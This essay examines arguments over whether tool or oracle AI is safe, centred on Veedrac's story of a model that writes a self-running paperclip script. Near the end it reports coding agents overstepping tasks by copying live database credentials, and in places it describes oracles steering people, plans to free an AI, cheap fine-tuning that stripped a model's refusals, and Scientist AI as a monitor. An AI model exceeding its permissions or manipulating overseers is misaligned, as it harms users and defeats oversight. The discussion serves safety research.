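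Optimization and agency are harder to separate over time. *Agents are dangerous*, an essay on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), holds that agents are even more likely to be dangerous than optimization in general. An agent built around general-purpose search can optimize anything it has a model of, and it can also give itself more optimization power, because becoming a better maximizer helps with almost any goal. A dog is a reassuring example of an agent partly because it cannot redesign its brain. The swarm in Veedrac's story does something close to that, gaining power by rewriting the loop while the model stays the same. Agency may therefore add little power at any one moment but still be how a system gains much more later.

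The commenter who took Yudkowsky to equate agency with optimality defined agency as coherent optimization. On this reading, the story is about a somewhat coherent optimizer that accidentally creates a fully coherent one, which may not share the first one's goals. Veedrac replied by quoting Yudkowsky, who had said it was unclear whether a hypothetical GPT-5 trained on human text and human ratings would ever learn the deep patterns behind science and engineering. Veedrac took this as a sign that Yudkowsky, too, distinguished being good at something from doing the optimizing.

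The quotation supports the distinction, but it also raises doubt about whether text training could produce a model as good as the one in the story. The commenter's reading changes less than it seems to, because the original model still returns the script and the builder still has to decide whether to run it, whether people call the model a weak optimizer or no optimizer at all.

### Optimal for which tasks

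Dkirmani's objection that "general optimality" has no meaning until somebody chooses the tasks applies to the whole argument, not only the script. In compression, for example, no program can shorten every string of *n* binary digits and still recover each one exactly, because there are 2ⁿ such strings but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty string. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method does better than any other when averaged evenly over every possible problem.

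Veedrac's reply is right about the real world, where problems share a lot of structure and a method that works on many of them will often work on more. But as dkirmani answered, which improvements count as useful still depends on what you value.

That dependence matters most for what counts as the "best" plan. The same model can produce a plan that gets the most paperclips or a plan that a sensible customer would be happiest with, and only the first has much reason to involve an agent. Training determines which of these the model aims for, through the texts it learns from and the answers its raters reward. Veedrac's model learned to imitate a helpful assistant, so it would rank plans by what such an assistant considers a better way to get paperclips. That assistant might well prefer the shopping list even if it could think of the script.

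## What the argument means for tool AI and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, for overlooking a safer kind of AI. Gwern Branwen quotes his proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves you free to ignore it. He then described two kinds of advanced AI that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool summarizes the result for a person, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out.

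Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool, because programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank a bad action first. But he saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive people deliberately, because neither the calculation nor the summary involves trying to get the action carried out.

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

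### Older objections

A common objection is that an oracle already has a goal, which is to give good answers. Branwen lists several versions from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, an oracle could improve its record by steering people towards easy questions, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict.

The obvious reply is that an oracle may simply give good answers without wanting anything. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac writes that people who consider this reply usually either expect the oracle to become an agent anyway or assume that a system with no agent in it must be too stupid to be dangerous.

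Armstrong's objection to tools, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), is closer to Veedrac's. He expected the most efficient plan for preventing human suffering to consist of small steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People would have to rely on the tool's summary to judge such a plan, so safety would depend almost entirely on what counts as a good summary. If a good summary were one that people in the future would agree with, a plan that rewired their minds to agree would score very well.

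Armstrong also thought that a tool would favour plans that people would not want to stop. A plan to kill everyone one at a time would not rank highly, because people would give up after the first couple of murders and the plan would fail. Because a superintelligent AI is so useful, many of the best plans would involve building another one or freeing the existing one. "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences," he wrote, ten years before Veedrac's paperclip script.

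Whether a tool would produce seductive plans depends on how it scores them, a point that commenters on Armstrong's post argued over. A score that measures only how well a plan would work once people carried it out doesn't favour persuasive plans, but one that also counts whether people will accept the plan does. The model in Veedrac's story seems to use the first kind of score, since it made no allowance for the builder's refusal.

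Another commenter thought Armstrong had assumed an opaque tool, when Karnofsky probably had in mind a transparent and much weaker one. Transparency would help, but Veedrac later pointed out its limits. You can know every line of an older version of Stockfish, a chess program, and still have no chance of beating it, because knowing how a program ranks its options doesn't tell you where a particular option will lead.

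Branwen objects that tools will lose to agents in competition. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. In general, the process can become at most 1/*h* times faster, where *h* is the share of time originally spent on review. Branwen also argues that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

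This has held up well as a prediction about what people would build, since several leading AI companies now offer agents that run commands on their users' computers. But it doesn't show that a tool is dangerous while people still use it as a tool.

Veedrac's argument applies even to a tool that remains a tool. The model in the story has no stake in giving good answers, doesn't try to persuade anyone and has no competitors. The danger is in its answer, which is code that would start pursuing paperclips if somebody ran it.

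### Blocking one means at a time

Near the end of the post, the builder tries to make the model safe with a series of restrictions. The first forbids the model to call itself, since that would make it an agent. The model immediately recommends getting another model and asking that one to generate the shell code, which is almost the same method but isn't covered by the rule.

A reader wondered whether companies would eventually train models to follow a similar rule, by having human raters mark down code that calls the model and looks like an agent. They expected this to make the models somewhat less capable. This training would probably work better than the builder's rule, because raters can recognize many versions of the same trick, but such code would still be an effective way to get paperclips.

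Next, the builder says that people will run a new paperclip factory and the model will only advise them. The model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, tiny machines that build copies of themselves. The factory stays under human control, but it now contains a machine that could kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong string of bits.

The builder then closes the factory and accepts help only with technology that already exists. The model helps make computers much better, which makes AI easier to build, and somebody else builds an AI that kills everyone.

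The post doesn't mention that the request becomes more ambitious as the rules get stricter. The original request was for paperclips by tomorrow, but the builder asks the factory adviser how to get the most paperclips in a year. A year leaves time for inventions that a day doesn't, so some of the added danger comes from the new request.

With the advice about the factory and the computers, the danger also comes from what people do with their knowledge rather than from the answer itself. A faster chip is not a plan for harming anyone, and it would bring dangerous AI just as close if human engineers had designed it. These two cases support the claim that rapid technological progress is dangerous more than the claim that excellent answers are dangerous in themselves. Veedrac does not equate these risks with the risk from AI itself, and allows that they may be easier to manage.

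In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give people, whether or not it ever escapes their control. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but an AI that greatly speeds up science might find one if one exists. Helpful knowledge is hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped lead to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

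Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a deadly virus. An AI can refuse that request, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will last. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Veedrac's builder never asks for anything harmful, so a model that refused only harmful requests would still have helped. But in both arguments, the model gives people a capability that someone careless or malicious could use.

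In a comment on *ASI existential risk*, a reader, Sharmake, agreed that alignment was no longer the top priority but still thought it worthwhile. Sharmake also doubted that any plausible technology except biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, could be a recipe for ruin. If so, governments could concentrate on a few dangerous fields. Nielsen considers a similar reply the best one: societies can control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and respond to problems as they arise. He expects this to work well at first, but fears that superintelligence will bring changes too sudden for institutions to keep up with.

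### Reading the code before running it

The strongest reply to Veedrac is in the post itself, where the builder reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac acknowledges that refraining would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the builder to run the code, and that without an agent "it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things".

A model's lack of aims is a large advantage for the people reviewing its output, because the model doesn't hide a dangerous line, argue with the reviewer or try again with a better disguise. Its mistakes may still be hard to spot, but it hasn't chosen them to get past a particular person. Training can weaken this advantage a little, since Veedrac's model learned to give plausible answers, which are more likely to pass review whether or not they are safe.

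The builder's job is also easy, because there are only a few lines of code to read and the builder knows some of the arguments about AI risk. A plan for a new kind of factory might run to thousands of pages, and the reviewer would then depend on a summary, as Armstrong feared. Branwen adds that people check a tool's answers less carefully as they come to trust it.

Even experts who understand a design can miss something important. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had no adversary and knew as much about such bombs as anyone.

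Human review works only if people do it. One commenter on Veedrac's post pointed out that "bored tech industry hackers" were already announcing a program for controlling a computer in plain English through GPT-3. The commenter later called the remark half a joke, but added that somebody could well build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button. Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code was no threat to humanity, and wanted readers to learn more than to avoid running code from neural networks. Text can affect the world in many ways, though code is an especially quick and precise one. Veedrac's broader lesson was that the indirect consequences of a model's answers matter more as models become more powerful.

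The commenter was right about the button, since coding agents now routinely run commands written by language models. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these agents go beyond what the user asked for. It combined four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times on harmless programming tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent only to move an old database to a new format. Agents opened a settings file and copied the live database's credentials into the files they produced.

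The agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate varied from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands, but GLM-5 overstepped in only 8% of runs in Claude Code. The agent program accounted for 56% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, the language model for 21%, and the particular combination of the two for the rest.

These figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The test favoured scenarios like those that had already caused trouble, added small nudges towards overreach, and counted any net addition or deletion of files, even one a user might have welcomed.

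The study tested only agents, so it can't show whether a model that just answers questions is safe. It is also weak evidence for Veedrac's main claim, because copying a password into a file is careless work rather than a brilliant solution. But the results for GLM-5 support part of the argument, since they show how much a model's effects can depend on the code around it. They also show that many people have given up the safeguard that protected Veedrac's builder.

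### An oracle that gives only probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for building AI that is not an agent. In the proposed system, called Scientist AI, one part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Given a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, the system would estimate the probability that *Y* is true.

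To do this, it averages over the theories instead of relying on the best one:

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Here P(*T*) is the weight given to theory *T* in light of the data, and the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a theory with a weight of 70% gives some action a 1% chance of causing harm, while a rival with a weight of 30% gives it a 40% chance. The system's answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 12.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report only 1%.

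Bengio and colleagues argue that losing control of an AI requires three things: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very few ways to affect the world, and have no goals. They propose several ways to keep it like this:

- Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, never for changing anything in the world.
- Each question would have only one correct probability, leaving no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system would reject questions about impossible situations, where the calculation amounts to dividing zero by zero and any answer would fit.
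- A prediction can make itself come true, for example by changing how people vote. Users could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.
- It would keep no memory between questions.
- It would prefer short theories. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and just 10 extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset.

The model in Veedrac's story already meets some of these conditions, but the script gets around them from outside. Bengio and colleagues recognize that somebody could do the same to Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach a goal, run the answers and feed the results back in.

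The danger in the builder's request for a better way to get paperclips depends heavily on what kind of answer the system gives. Scientist AI, used as a pure estimator, would not write the script. The builder would have to supply it and ask, for example, how likely it is to produce 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow. The answer would be a number between 0 and 1, which can't contain a program. But somebody still has to think of the plans. If the builder wrote a small program that generated a million plans, used Scientist AI to estimate each one's probability of success, and kept the plan with the highest, that program would be doing the search, and the plan it selected could be as dangerous as anything in the story.

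An oracle that proposes plans does the search itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans could bring back the risks of an agent, because picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward. One way to reduce this risk is to sample plans in proportion to their chance of success, instead of always taking the best. All else being equal, a plan that is certain to work would come up only twice as often as one with a 50% chance. If the request is for 500 paperclips, the shopping list could still come up often. But if the request is for a billion by tomorrow, the shopping list has almost no chance of success, and the sample would contain mostly extreme plans.

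Bengio and colleagues' main protection against dangerous plans is to also use Scientist AI to check other AIs or another copy of itself. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violates the safety rules under at least one plausible interpretation, and block the action if that probability is too high. It would decide, in place of the builder, not to run the script. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which a tired human reviewer may not be.

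Such a check should work much better on the script than on the advice about computers. To block that advice, the system would have to predict that someone else would use faster chips to build a dangerous AI years later. A threshold strict enough to catch this would probably also block a lot of useful technology. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse, and also call for laws and international treaties.

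Scientist AI was also largely a plan when Bengio and colleagues described it. Researchers had tried the methods for building its theories only in narrow fields, with much smaller networks than leading models use. For the short term, Bengio's group proposed adapting existing language models to do the checking. Competition is another difficulty, for the reasons Branwen gave, and the group partly accepted that people will build agents anyway when it proposed using Scientist AI as a check.

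### Sharing values instead of blocking means

A system that blocks harmful actions needs some account of what counts as harm. Scientist AI therefore still faces the problem of human values, although it moves the problem from the AI's goals to the safety rules.

One reader of Veedrac's post suggested a more direct approach, asking the model to design a self-improving agent that would do what all sentient beings would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Karnofsky had similarly hoped that a tool could help people work out how to make an AI friendly. But whoever asked for the design would have to judge whether it was right, and could not safely test it by running it.

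The builder only blocked particular means and left the system's values different from people's. Another approach is to get the system to share people's values. Veedrac later wrote that a well-aligned system "simply won't make the choices that the one in the story did". For a model with no wants, sharing people's values presumably means ranking answers by everything people care about, not only by the number of paperclips.
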